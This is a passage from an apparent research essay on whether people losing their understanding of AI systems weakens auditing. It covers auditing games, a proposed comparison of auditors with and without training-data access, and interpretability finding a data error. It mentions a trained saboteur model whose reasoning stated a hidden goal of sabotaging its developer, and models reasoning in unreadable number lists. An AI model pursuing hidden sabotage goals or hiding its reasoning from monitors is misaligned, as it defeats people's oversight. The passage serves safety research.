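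Stanford's history raises a different difficulty for the argument from lost understanding. The scientists who overlooked alternatives understood their subject as well as anyone at the time. If such experts regularly overlook things, losing their understanding may make less difference than the argument implies. A defender can reasonably answer that scientists eventually thought of the alternatives because they kept learning, and that people who leave all the research to AI systems may stop learning. But this answer concerns how fast people correct their mistakes over decades, and it assumes that the AI systems won't explain what they find.

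One remedy is to have people and AI models with different backgrounds propose failures, so that no single person has to understand everything. This applies an idea from *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), which draws on Stanford's work and urges scientists to develop more rival theories so that each faces a stronger challenge. The remedy would work badly if every tester were a copy of the same model.

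### What a defender of the argument has to show

The argument depends on there being a failure that people would find if they understood the system and miss if they didn't. AI testers would have to miss it too, since otherwise their understanding could replace ours. It would also have to do irreversible damage before anybody recognised it from its effects. Such a failure is easy to imagine, and the vault example has most of these features, but none of the experiments described so far demonstrates one.

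A modified auditing game could test part of this. Researchers could give one group of auditors a model with its training data, its development records and the best tools for reading its internals, and another group only the model. Both groups would report any harm they found, whether or not anyone had planted it, and judges who didn't know which group had written each report would decide which harms were real. The difference between the groups' results would roughly measure what people would lose without that extra access.

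Any loss of understanding has to be judged against present models. People already understand the mechanisms of these models poorly, so they would mainly lose their knowledge of how a model was made.

That knowledge is valuable. In the game with the hidden motive, early successes depended on the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give a real example. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had misidentified the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated responses.

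An AI designer could make the same mistake on a far larger scale, in data that no person had read. But if the developer kept the data, people or AI agents could still search it after something went wrong. Much of this loss is avoidable if the designers keep honest records and the search agents are reliable. Lermen doubts that people can count on reliable agents, because producing a trustworthy AI overseer is an unsolved problem in alignment research.

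A change in how models reason could add to the risk. A model's written chain of thought is an incomplete record of its reasoning, but it often helps auditors. One of the saboteurs trained by Treutlein and colleagues wrote in its reasoning that it had a "hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic. Lermen describes research on models that reason in lists of numbers instead, and suggests that an AI researcher looking for efficiency might adopt such methods. A judge would then have only the model's actions to read, and harmful and harmless actions can look the same for a long time. This would make the failure definition harder to apply, even if nobody's concept of failure had changed. Developers could avoid this by refusing to let AI researchers give up readable reasoning for efficiency, and Lermen recommends that anyone who relies on readable reasoning at least check whether training is preserving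 it.
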